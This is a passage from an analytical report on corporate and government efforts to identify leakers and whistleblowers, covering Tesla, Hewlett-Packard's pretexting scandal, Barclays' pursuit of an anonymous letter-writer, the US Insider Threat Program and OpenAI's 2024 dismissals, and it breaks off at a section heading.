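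The case ended in a settlement that Du approved around 1 December 2020. According to *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud* (Chiem, 2020), Tripp, by then without a lawyer, agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 on top of an earlier $25,000 court sanction. He did not contest that he had violated trade-secret and computer crime laws and his employment agreement, and he accepted a ban on discussing his time at Tesla. Because the case settled, these points are not trial findings.

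Tripp also acknowledged that a short-seller, Cable Car Capital, had funded his countersuit. This seems to partly support Musk's suspicion of short-sellers, which he had held from the start, but the money paid for litigation after Tripp's dismissal and is little evidence of why Tripp contacted reporters in May.

### The investigators who became whistleblowers

Sean Gouthro, the factory's security manager, had helped find Tripp. After Tesla fired Gouthro in December 2018, he filed his own whistleblower report with the SEC. He alleged that investigators had hacked Tripp's phone, had him followed and misled the police about it. He said that during breaks in Tripp's interview, he saw a colleague reading Tripp's texts and emails as Tripp sent them. He also said that private detectives found Tripp in Reno before the police did, and that his boss told him not to tell the police. According to Gouthro,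 Musk knew that Tripp had not hacked or sabotaged anything.

Tesla called the allegations "untrue and sensationalized" without answering them individually. It said that Gouthro had raised no concerns until it dismissed him for poor performance, which he disputes. His account of the log search agrees with the court record, so he seems to have known the investigation well. The hacking claim is weaker because Tripp may have been using an account or device that Tesla could already monitor, which would look much like hacking to someone glancing at a colleague's screen.

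Karl Hansen, who worked under Gouthro, accused Tesla of ignoring theft and drug dealing at the factory. Tesla fired him the day he returned to work after a television interview. Antinoro looked into the drug allegations and did not find them credible. Hansen and Gouthro also claimed, without offering proof, that an investigator had installed a device to monitor everyone's private communications at the factory.

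Hansen sued for retaliation, but an arbitrator decided that he had not engaged in legally protected activity. Kim (2024) reported in *Split 9th Circ. Won't Revive Tesla Worker's Whistleblower Suit* that a divided appeals court held he could not reopen the question. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. These decisions settled his retaliation claim but did not address the alleged surveillance.

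Gicinto and Nocon had been through something similar at Uber, where they worked before Tesla. A colleague there, Richard Jacobs, had accused security staff of secretly recording rival executives and Uber's own employees. Jacobs later withdrew some of his claims, and the two men sued him for defamation.

A leader who uses a security team against a whistleblower has to let more people see what is going on. In the earlier example of five people who each report a secret with probability 0.2, the chance that all stay silent is 33%. If three investigators also learn the secret and are just as likely to report it, the chance falls to 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In practice investigators may be less likely to talk, especially if the leader picks them. Gouthro says Musk personally interviewed Gicinto and Nocon. Gouthro came forward only after losing his job, too late to help Tripp during the investigation.

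### Lukasz Krupski and the Tesla Files

Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service technician in Norway, burned his hands putting out a car fire in 2019. Musk thanked him by email and invited suggestions, so Krupski wrote back about missing fire extinguishers and other hazards. Within weeks he noticed monitoring software on his work laptop, and his manager told him the emails had caused trouble, according to *Lukasz Krupski*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The timing suggests the emails may have prompted the monitoring, though companies also install such software routinely.

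In 2021 Krupski found that he could open almost any company file, including invoices for surveillance of employees whom Tesla considered "insider threats". He also found thousands of customer complaints about cars accelerating or braking unexpectedly. He reported to the SEC and the US road safety regulator that November, and Tesla dismissed him the next month. He later gave the material anonymously to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published the "Tesla Files" in May 2023. Details in the newspaper's questions led Tesla to suspect a former technical employee, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski*. Tesla obtained an injunction against him, and police searched his home and seized his devices.

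Tesla had a legitimate complaint about the leak. SlashGear's *Even Elon Musk Was A Victim In This Massive Data Breach* reported that the files contained the Social Security numbers of 75,735 employees, but Handelsblatt did not publish them.

In July 2024 a Norwegian district court lifted the injunction. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024) quotes the court's finding that Krupski's actions were "legitimate whistleblowing" and that he had tried to raise his concerns internally first. In December the court found that Tesla had retaliated unlawfully and awarded him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000), plus nearly 2 million kroner in legal costs. Krupski writes in *Support Truth and Justice* that Norway's Supreme Court refused Tesla's final appeal in March 2026 and that a further hearing on compensation was due that April.

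Tripp had also complained internally before he went to the press. His case differs from Krupski's in that Krupski reported to regulators while still employed and worked under Norwegian law. But the Norwegian court considered what Krupski had disclosed and why he had gone outside the company, whereas the Nevada case depended mainly on whether Tripp had permission. Krupski won, but he was unemployed and in debt afterward.

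## Hewlett-Packard and Barclays: investigations ordered from the top

Official records document the investigations at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the British bank Barclays far better than the alleged spying at Tesla. HP's chair wanted to know which director was talking to the press, and Barclays' chief executive wanted to know who had criticised him in an anonymous letter. At both companies, employees objected while the search was under way.

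### HP's search for a boardroom source

Patricia Dunn became HP's non-executive chair in early 2005. She testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing in September 2006 that seven of the nine directors had individually asked her to find out who was leaking the board's discussions (*Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, 2006). The board never voted on an investigation. The directors had some reason for concern, since leaks can move share prices and give some investors an unfair advantage.

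Dunn had no staff. She went to HP's finance chief, who sent her to the head of global security, who sent her to Ron DeLia, a private investigator. DeLia ordered phone records from a firm called Action Research Group, which bought them from subcontractors. The first search ran from April to August 2005 and failed. New leaks followed in January 2006, and Dunn and Mark Hurd, by then chief executive, agreed to try again. Dunn said she suggested an outside firm, but that Ann Baskins, the general counsel, wanted Kevin Hunsaker to run the second search. Hunsaker was the lawyer in charge of HP's ethics investigations, and he reported to Baskins.

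Fred Adler, an HP investigator, told Congress that staff signed an agreement giving the company access to their work computers, email and office phone records. HP had no such access to records of calls from a director's home or a reporter's mobile, so its subcontractors used "pretexting", which means impersonating a customer to get their records. Baskins's notes from June 2005 describe the method as calling the phone company and saying, "I didn't make the call."

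According to Representative Edward Markey, the spying affected nine reporters, seven directors, two employees and relatives. One subcontractor sent in call records for a director's wife and for the couple's fax machine. HP was looking for a single director, but a reporter's phone records can expose any source. The same search could have exposed an employee who had called one of the nine reporters about a dangerous product.

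In February 2006 the team also emailed Dawn Kawamoto, a reporter at the news site CNET, posing as an invented disgruntled employee called "Jacob". They attached tracing software to a message, hoping she would forward it to George Keyworth, the director they suspected. Dunn called the idea "very clever" in an email and referred the team to Hurd for approval, which she understood he gave. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that Hurd said he had not known the details of the investigation. The tracer was Adler's idea, and he said in its defence that HP had used the same tool to locate stolen products and that it had recently helped to find a child at risk.

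### Why HP's lawyers did not stop it

Legal review should have ended the pretexting, because California law already prohibited getting customer records from a utility, including a phone company, under false pretences. But Hunsaker, who would normally have investigated a breach of HP's ethics rules, was running the search himself.

On 30 January 2006 Hunsaker discussed the phone records with Anthony Gentilucci, HP's manager of global investigations. Gentilucci said that DeLia's investigators called operators "under some ruse", and judged this "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked."

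A week later Vincent Nye, who worked for Gentilucci, wrote to him that the method was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked him to stop it immediately. Adler complained to his own manager, who took the matter to Gentilucci and Hunsaker, the people the complaint was about. The reply was that at least two lawyers had reviewed the methods and found them legal.

Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said the committee had found only one legal opinion, which a law clerk had written and DeLia's own lawyer had supplied. Dunn believed there was another memo. She said she had relied on Baskins, who she thought had relied on Hunsaker. Larry Sonsini, HP's outside lawyer, saw a report on the investigation in April and asked Baskins whether it had been legal, and she assured him that it had. HP wanted his advice on what to do about Keyworth, and he took the question of legality no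 further. Each of them relied on someone closer to the investigators, and nobody independent checked how the records had been obtained.

The board was no better able to check. Its members were suspects, so Dunn told them only that an investigation was under way. This secrecy was a sensible way to catch a leaker, but it left the people who had asked for the investigation unable to supervise it. Dunn was also a suspect, and investigators obtained her phone records too.

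Accounts differ on how much Dunn knew. DeLia told Sonsini's firm he had no doubt that he had explained impersonation to her, but he refused to testify. Dunn swore that she did not understand this until the summer of 2006 and that she had believed the records came from public sources. Even by that account, she had not questioned whether other people's phone records were publicly available.

### How the spying came out

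On 18 May 2006 the directors learned that Keyworth was the source. He admitted it but refused to resign, according to InternetNews' *Leak Probe Ripples HP Board*. Another director, the venture capitalist Thomas Perkins, resigned on the spot and walked out.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), Perkins was protesting against the treatment of Keyworth, not the spying. He thought Dunn should have dealt with Keyworth privately instead of naming him to the whole board, and he objected to the board's vote to ask for Keyworth's resignation over what he saw as a fairly minor offence. According to Dunn, Perkins complained about the investigation itself only about a month later. Sonsini checked with HP's lawyers and told Perkins the investigation had been "well done and within legal limits".

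HP had announced Perkins's resignation without giving the reasons. Perkins and SEC staff questioned whether that was adequate, and on 6 September Hewlett-Packard's *8-K* (2006), a filing for investors, gave the company's account of the dispute. Perkins had already left the board and had little to fear from HP, whereas Nye and Adler, who had objected seven months earlier, still worked there.

Dunn had planned to step down as chair in January, but she left in late September instead and Hurd replaced her, as JURIST's *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns* (2006) reported. Baskins resigned on the morning of the hearing. She and nine other witnesses, including Hunsaker, Gentilucci and DeLia, refused to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves.

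Those at the top faced modest legal consequences. California charged Dunn and several others with crimes, but those charges had been dropped by May 2007, according to CFO's *HP Settles Charges Over Board Shakeup* (2007). One subcontractor, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty to federal charges. HP paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with the state. The SEC's case covered only the failure to explain Perkins's resignation. The SEC imposed no fine and HP admitted no wrongdoing, according to Parloff's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007). A bill against pretexting had been stalled in Congress since the spring. After the scandal, Congress passed a law that made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception.

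### Barclays: the first attempt

Keyworth's leak exposed no wrongdoing that anyone has identified. The letters at Barclays were closer to whistleblowing, because they raised concerns about the conduct of Jes Staley, who had become chief executive in December 2015.

The main source is the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). On 21 June 2016 a Barclays director received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and criticised the hiring of a senior executive and the way Staley had handled concerns about this person at a previous employer. The bank's compliance department treated the letter as whistleblowing. Three days later the New York office received a second letter with similar complaints, from people who said they worked for Barclays.

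Staley believed that former colleagues at his old employer were behind a malicious campaign, although he also thought some of the older allegations were true. On 28 June he asked Group Security, the bank's security department, to identify the author of the first letter. He did not try to identify the author of the second because it seemed to come from employees, though he suspected the same people had written both.

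The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him not to try to identify the authors, because the letters might be whistleblowing. Staley was frustrated but agreed. The whistleblowing team told Group Security to stop before it had taken any specific steps to find the author, so the bank's safeguards had worked up to this point.

### The second attempt

On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told Group Security he had clearance to resume the search. He had no such clearance, and he did not tell the board, the lawyers or the compliance department what he was doing.

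The letter to Barclays came by post, so there was no access log to trace, but Group Security had the envelope. A Barclays analyst in the United States worked out which post office it had come from and got help from the US Postal Inspection Service, a law enforcement agency, according to Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*. Barclays told a postal inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity", although it was a complaint about hiring. The FCA's notice mentions only unnamed "contacts", which makes the episode sound much less serious.

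By 27 July the bank knew when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. Staley texted for an update on 2 August, and Group Security said it was trying to get video of the purchase. The next day it told him that it could not get the video and had failed to identify the author, and Barclays never found out who wrote the letter. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to it, but there wasn't.

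### Why the advice to Staley did not hold

Barclays' policy protected anonymous whistleblowers unless the whistleblowing team had first found their allegations both false and malicious. In practice, the compliance department decided whether a search was justified. This process should have stopped Staley, but Group Security took his word that he had clearance and did not call the compliance department, which would have ended the search.

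Regulators differ somewhat on how clearly Staley had been warned. The FCA accepted that he misunderstood the conversation of 8 July, although its notice records that he was told then that this was not a case for identifying the author. In the New York regulator's account, as Hamblin reports it, the head of the whistleblowing team urged Staley not to try and came away thinking Staley had agreed. Nobody in compliance put the advice in writing. It is hard to see how Staley could have taken that conversation as permission, but a written refusal would have left much less room for misunderstanding, and Group Security could have asked to see it.

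Another weakness of the policy was that it covered only employees, and Staley thought the author was an outsider. Investigators often cannot tell whether an anonymous writer is an employee without identifying the writer, so a rule that protects only employees gives them a reason to do so. The whistleblowing team avoided this problem by treating internal and external reports alike. New rules extended protection to "any person" on 7 September 2016, about a month after the search ended.

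Staley was also too involved in an inquiry that partly concerned him. New York regulators found that senior managers, including Staley, had passed round the first letter instead of sending it to the whistleblowing team, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. He then received updates on the team's investigation and resumed the search after misreading one of them. Barclays required annual whistleblowing training for all staff except its most senior managers and board members, who were best able to order such a search.

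The board learned of the search in early 2017, roughly five months after it ended, though the FCA does not explain how the board found out. The board commissioned its own investigation and informed the regulators. By then the whistleblowing team had found the letters' allegations "unsubstantiated", and the FCA took no position on whether they were accurate. Staley's conduct would have been a problem either way, because he tried to identify the author while the inquiry was still open.

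### The penalties

In May 2018 the FCA fined Staley £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, imposed a parallel fine of £321,230 in its *Final Notice* (2018). The total of £642,430 was about 14% of the annual pay the FCA used in its calculation. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus.

Both regulators reasoned that Staley, as a subject of the complaint and a key witness, had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. They added that identifying the first letter's author could have led him to the people who wrote the second, whom he knew the policy might protect. They concluded that he failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity. He kept his job at the time, which some commentators criticised, according to MinterEllison's *First case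 brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR*. He left in 2021, and the FCA banned him from senior financial roles in 2025 over a separate matter.

New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018. According to the law firm Orrick (2018), the fine was for poor governance and controls over the whistleblowing programme and for failing to report the misconduct as soon as the bank discovered it. The department also blamed "a few influential members of the bank's top echelon" for not taking whistleblowers' anonymity seriously enough.

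The Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to tell British regulators every year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. This requirement may matter more than the fines, because it gave people outside the chief executive's control a way to learn of such searches. They would learn of them only afterwards, however, whereas some current proposals would require approval in advance. The requirement also depended on the bank's reporting staff knowing about the search, and in July 2016 Staley had not told them.

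## The US federal Insider Threat Program: leakers treated like spies

The searches at HP and Barclays each began because someone at the top wanted to find one person. By contrast, US agencies that use classified computer networks have to monitor their staff all the time, even when nothing has leaked. President Obama ordered this in 2011, and by 2014 the programmes covered millions of employees and contractors. The founding documents explicitly protect lawful whistleblowing, so later events give some indication of how well such wording protects whistleblowers in practice.

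### From Manning to the minimum standards

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and sent them to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes secret material. The White House carried out a seven-month review, according to SC Magazine's *White House order tackles insider threat post-WikiLeaks*, and on 7 October 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A national task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, writes the common rules.

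Many of these agencies have little to do with defence. Truthout's *Obama’s Crackdown Views Leaks as Aiding Enemies of US* (2013), a reprint of an investigation by the McClatchy newspapers, lists the Peace Corps, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education among them.

On 21 November 2012 Obama issued a national policy and minimum standards. Both texts are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Each agency must:

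- be able to monitor what users do on all its classified networks;
- give insider-threat staff access to security and personnel records, including polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, print logs, payroll files and disciplinary files;
- have every employee with a security clearance sign an agreement that their activity on any agency network, classified or not, could be used against them;
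- train those employees within 30 days, and every year afterwards, to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

These records reveal much more when combined. A print log shows that someone printed a report, and the personnel file may show that the same person was recently disciplined after an argument with a manager. The Supreme Court's investigators had to combine such records by hand after the *Dobbs* leak.

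The standards also require a procedure for insider-threat staff to request especially sensitive material, and they give inspector general files as an example. An inspector general's office is an agency's internal watchdog and receives whistleblowers' complaints about misconduct. The standards leave unclear whether the office may refuse a request for its records.

### One definition for spies, terrorists and leakers

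The 2012 policy defines an insider threat in almost the same way as CISA and, like CISA, groups "unauthorized disclosure of national security information" with espionage and terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* pointed out that agencies could now use their counterintelligence and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers.

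The policy's glossary defines counterintelligence as work against spying, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or terrorists. An official who talks to an American newspaper normally acts for none of these, but the policy directs agencies to use counterintelligence staff against every kind of insider threat.

There is a reasonable case for a single definition that covers both leaking and spying. Foreign intelligence services can read leaks published in a newspaper, and an agent named there is in danger whatever the leaker intended. In May 2013 Obama defended leak investigations by saying that leaks can put soldiers and intelligence officers at risk. The same software can also detect both activities. The case is weaker once investigators have a suspect, because it then matters a great deal what the documents revealed and whether the person had already tried to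 report it.

McClatchy's reporters obtained documents showing how agencies applied the policy. A Defense Department strategy from June 2012 described leaking as "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". It instructed managers to penalise employees who failed to report security breaches, including their own. The Department of Education warned staff that stress, divorce, money problems or "frustrations with co-workers or the organization" might turn a colleague into a threat. A Defense Security Service pamphlet listed working outside normal hours as reportable. The Army required its personnel to report even disclosures of unclassified information.

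Complaining about the organisation could also attract attention. Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA officer, told McClatchy that security officials began scrutinising her after she complained internally about mismanagement in Baghdad. The CIA declined to comment, so only her side is public.

A senior Pentagon official replied that the aim was to reach people with personal problems before they turned to violence, theft or espionage. Past cases give this some support. Jonathan Pollard, a navy analyst who spied for Israel, had failed polygraph tests without prompting an investigation, and the authorities caught him only after a colleague saw him leaving a secure building with classified documents. But seeing someone remove classified documents is much better evidence of wrongdoing than knowing about a personal problem such as a divorce.

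The executive order forbids using the programme against lawful whistleblowing. A second Pentagon official, a critic of the programme, thought this left a gap because whistleblower laws deal with retaliation: "That doesn't mean you can't profile them before they're retaliated against."

### Grassley and the FBI

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had co-written the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, wanted to know whether the FBI taught its staff to distinguish whistleblowers from threats. In December 2013 he asked the bureau for two training films, *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*, and any other training materials. The FBI sent the films with a reply dated two weeks later and offered a briefing. The briefing took place on 4 April 2014 and went badly.

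In *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate speech given six days later, Grassley (2014) said the head of the FBI's programme had told Senate staff not to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and its staff would then know to avoid them. According to Grassley, the FBI officials walked out after ten minutes and refused to discuss whistleblowing further.

The FBI (2014) recorded in its log of the meeting that its agents had come to discuss insider threats but the Senate staff would talk only about whistleblowers. It accused the staff of badgering and "bad faith". An FBI spokesman later told The Washington Post that the bureau had no plan to register whistleblowers and that there had been a misunderstanding about the nature of the briefing. News Sniffer has a copy of the Post's story, titled *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers,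 critics say*.

The FBI's log of the meeting does not mention registration, but it records an official explaining that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspends any insider-threat investigation of a whistleblower. That would help an employee who has reported openly. It would help a confidential whistleblower only if investigators found out who the person was, which the person was trying to prevent. So Grassley's objection holds even if the FBI's version of the meeting is accurate.

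Agencies can get around this problem without a list of names. Grassley suggested that they separate whistleblowers' communications from the rest of what they collect, let only a few people see them, and never pass them to the official accused of wrongdoing. This protects people best if the software can recognise the recipient, such as a congressional office or an inspector general's hotline, before anyone reads the message.

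Grassley also worried about plans to extend the monitoring. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, had told a Senate committee in February 2014 that he wanted a system for watching the electronic behaviour of people with clearances "on the job as well as off the job". An intelligence official later told the Post that there were no plans to monitor employees' use of private computers after hours.

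### The written safeguards

Section 7(e) of the executive order goes further than a ban on retaliation. Under it, the activities the order directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. If agencies followed it fully, they would not even look for lawful whistleblowers. But the order creates no right enforceable in court, so an employee whose agency ignored the clause could not sue under it.

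The minimum standards require agencies to consult their lawyers and civil liberties officials and to respect whistleblower protections. The National Insider Threat Task Force (2018) repeated this in later guidance. Training is less well covered. The 2012 policy envisaged telling employees about safeguards against unnecessary monitoring and retaliation, but the four compulsory topics for staff training in the minimum standards are:

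1. why employees should detect and report potential threats;
2. how adversaries recruit insiders;
3. what the warning signs are;
4. which reporting rules apply.

An agency could cover all four without mentioning that employees may take evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general.

Agency heads also choose the officials who run the programme and those who review its compliance with the law. The national task force can carry out its own assessments, which gives some independence, but an employee with a complaint about an agency head would still have reason to be uneasy.

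Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama issued on 10 October 2012, protects employees with access to classified information from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general. The protection covers retaliatory loss of a security clearance, which usually means losing the job. It does not cover leaks to the press. A report for Congress, *Intelligence whistleblower protections* (Perry, 2014), found that a 2014 law appeared to write some of the directive's protections into statute and extend them, with separate rules for personnel decisions and clearances. Grassley had complained that the directive was weaker than provisions he had drafted, and that Obama had undercut support for them in Congress by issuing it.

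Directive 19 applies when an agency punishes someone, so it does little about an agency that has read a whistleblower's messages but so far done nothing else.

### Monitoring that captured protected messages

In March 2014, CIA security staff read emails between congressional staff and Daniel Meyer, whose job was to help whistleblowers across the intelligence agencies. They had obtained the emails during an inquiry prompted by routine counterintelligence monitoring. Most concerned pending or developing whistleblower complaints, according to a memo quoted by The Hill. CIA security then compiled a report with excerpts, according to Federal News Network. The Hill wrote that CIA leaders learned of the contents, contrary to an assurance from Clapper.

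Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, notified the congressional intelligence committees. In *Whistleblowers*, Eddington (2018) quotes his view that the monitoring was "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence purposes, but McCullough was concerned about whistleblowers' confidentiality and a possible "chilling effect". If he was right about the law, the monitoring could threaten that confidentiality without anyone breaking a rule. Searching Meyer's mailbox was especially risky because it could expose many people's complaints at once.

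Eddington, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the monitoring was probably illegal. He cites a provision that cuts off the salary of officials who stop employees from contacting Congress. His argument is not very convincing, because the act he cites became law nine months after the memos, and reading an email does not obviously stop anyone from sending it.

A related incident is more troubling, if the anonymous sources behind it are right. The National Memo's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* reported that David Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, had somehow obtained an email from Meyer to Grassley's office about allegations that Buckley himself had failed to properly investigate retaliation against a CIA official.

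Grassley asked for the release of McCullough's classified memos in April 2014 and was still asking in a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2017). A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, delivered declassified versions in November 2018 (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications*, 2018). He did so within weeks of a new request, which suggests that the earlier delay of more than four years was avoidable.

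The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also collected similar messages. According to Grassley, its surveillance of certain whistleblowers captured passwords to their personal email, messages to their lawyers, and confidential communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. The FDA was watching particular people, whereas the CIA came across Meyer's emails through routine monitoring. In both cases, officials obtained messages that employees had good reason to think were private.

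### Watchdogs under pressure

Most of the safeguards depend on an inspector general who is willing and able to act. Meyer's employer put him on leave in late 2017 and dismissed him in March 2018, a few months after he filed a whistleblower complaint of his own. The timing does not prove retaliation, but it can't have reassured anyone thinking of contacting his office.

Eddington also cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2015, the Defense Department's inspector general closed 1,094 of 1,197 whistleblower complaints (91%) without an investigation. Some of those complaints were surely weak or outside the office's remit, so the figure does not show how many people the office failed. A prospective whistleblower might still infer from it that *p*, the chance that a report works, is low.

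The 1989 act required the Attorney General to write whistleblower rules for the FBI, but the rules did not appear until 1997. By then Fred Whitehurst, an FBI explosives expert, had written almost 250 letters to the Justice Department's inspector general about failings in the crime laboratory. According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, the GAO later found that the department did not consistently follow its own rules on investigating retaliation at the FBI.

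In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress could make up for some of the lost oversight, but the effort to expose the CIA's monitoring had relied heavily on one senator, Grassley. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that Grassley, now chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had become reluctant to challenge the Trump administration, even over whistleblowers. He denies abandoning oversight.

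### Effectiveness and false alarms

An early sign of the programme's limits came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, used a thumb drive to take the documents he leaked, despite tight restrictions on such devices. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told McClatchy that nothing done in the previous two years had stopped Snowden. This is a fair criticism of progress up to then, though the minimum standards were only about six months old. Many agencies were still working to meet them in 2018.

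Log searches have done better at finding sources afterwards, as in the 2017 case of the printed intelligence report.

Judging people by their behaviour has a weaker basis. Schneier (2013), in *Obama's Continuing War Against Leakers*, quotes a second McClatchy investigation, which found that the profiling techniques were "not scientifically proven to work". Even a good test would produce many false alarms, because very few employees are spies or leakers. Nearly five million people had access to classified material in 2013. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of them were spies or leakers, and that a test caught 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 400 spies or leakers and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a spy or leaker.

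No public evaluation appears to give the programme's false-alarm rate or the number of leaks it has prevented. Agencies should have much of the data, because the minimum standards require procedures for documenting each reported case and the action taken. But the annual reports to agency heads need only cover accomplishments, resources, risks, recommendations and obstacles, so they can omit how many loyal employees the programme investigated.

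### Polygraphs and secrecy agreements, 2025–2026

A polygraph measures breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, and an examiner looks for signs of deception. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said her department would use polygraphs to find employees who were leaking plans for immigration raids. The FBI confirmed in April that it was testing staff to trace leaks. The New York Times reported in July that examiners had asked some senior FBI employees whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. Leaking a raid in advance could endanger officers, but examiners who ask whether employees have criticised the director are testing their loyalty to him.

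That October, The Washington Post reported draft Pentagon plans for random polygraphs and secrecy agreements for more than 5,000 people. The agreements would have covered non-public information, a much broader category than classified information. The Pentagon called the report untrue.

The department had tried something similar in 1987. According to Grassley, it asked Ernest Fitzgerald, who had exposed a $2.3 billion overrun on a military aircraft, to sign an agreement covering "classifiable" information, which included anything officials might classify later. Congress responded by barring federal money from being used to enforce secrecy agreements that interfere with employees' right to inform Congress, and in 2012 it made the protection permanent. Federal secrecy agreements must now state that they do not override whistleblower rights, though an employee who remembers only the threat of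 punishment may still keep quiet.

The Pentagon's most prominent polygraph campaign came in August 2026, after news reports that the war with Iran was running down stocks of long-range weapons, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon straps its own staff to lie detectors* (2026). Investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that those tested included some of the military's highest-ranking officials.

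It is hard to say whether these leaks were whistleblowing. An enemy would like to know how many missiles the United States has left, which is a strong reason for secrecy in wartime. But Trump had denied reports of a munitions shortage, and voters and Congress have an interest in knowing whether his denial was true.

The Pentagon may not have learned much from the tests. O'Neill (2026), drawing on 27 years at the CIA, argues in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that polygraphs are more theatre than fact and can convey false certainty. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered an example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. On an optimistic assumption about accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, or 16%. At those rates, if one of the 50 Joint Staff members was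 the leaker, about eight of the other 49 would fail, and the leaker would have a one in five chance of passing.

The council thought polygraphs worked better for questions about a specific event than for general screening, so they might do somewhat better than this in a leak investigation. But an officer who had lawfully told a congressional committee about the shortage could truthfully deny leaking to the press and still have good reason to be nervous during the test.

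## OpenAI's dismissals over alleged leaks, 2024 and 2026

Executive Order 13587 directs US agencies not to look for lawful whistleblowers, but no such order covers private AI companies. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024 and three more in the autumn of 2026. Most of the five worked on safety. Each time, the company gave a short, general reason, while some of the researchers described events at length. Outsiders therefore know much more about the researchers' side, though it is not necessarily more accurate.

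### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

On 11 April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. The report did not say what either of them had allegedly leaked.

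Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, introduced it as the story "at least according to Leopold". That caution is sensible because Aschenbrenner is the only source for most of what follows.

By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote a memo saying that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

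A company lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI and security, and about his and his team's loyalty. OpenAI found the alleged leak by going through his messages and documents. He had sent a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures to three outside researchers for comments. He said that staff often did this at the time and that he had first removed a sensitive detail about a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that, without the security memo, he would have received a warning instead of being fired.

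An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and informed its board before he joined. This timing conflicts with his account, unless the two sides mean different incidents.

Neither side has published the document or the formal warning, and the three recipients remain unnamed. Izmailov does not seem to have given a comparable account, so it is unclear whether his case had much to do with Aschenbrenner's. Both sides may be partly right. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule that OpenAI usually enforced lightly, and OpenAI may have punished him harder because he had gone to the board. Lawyers call this a mixed motive, which is hard to prove from outside.

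If OpenAI searched his files before it suspected him of sharing that document, the violation is weaker evidence of why it dismissed him. A thorough search of anyone's files will often find a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 20 rules on handling information, and an ordinary employee has a 5% chance of having broken each one. The chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An employer that wants to dismiss someone could therefore search first and choose a reason afterwards.

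### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

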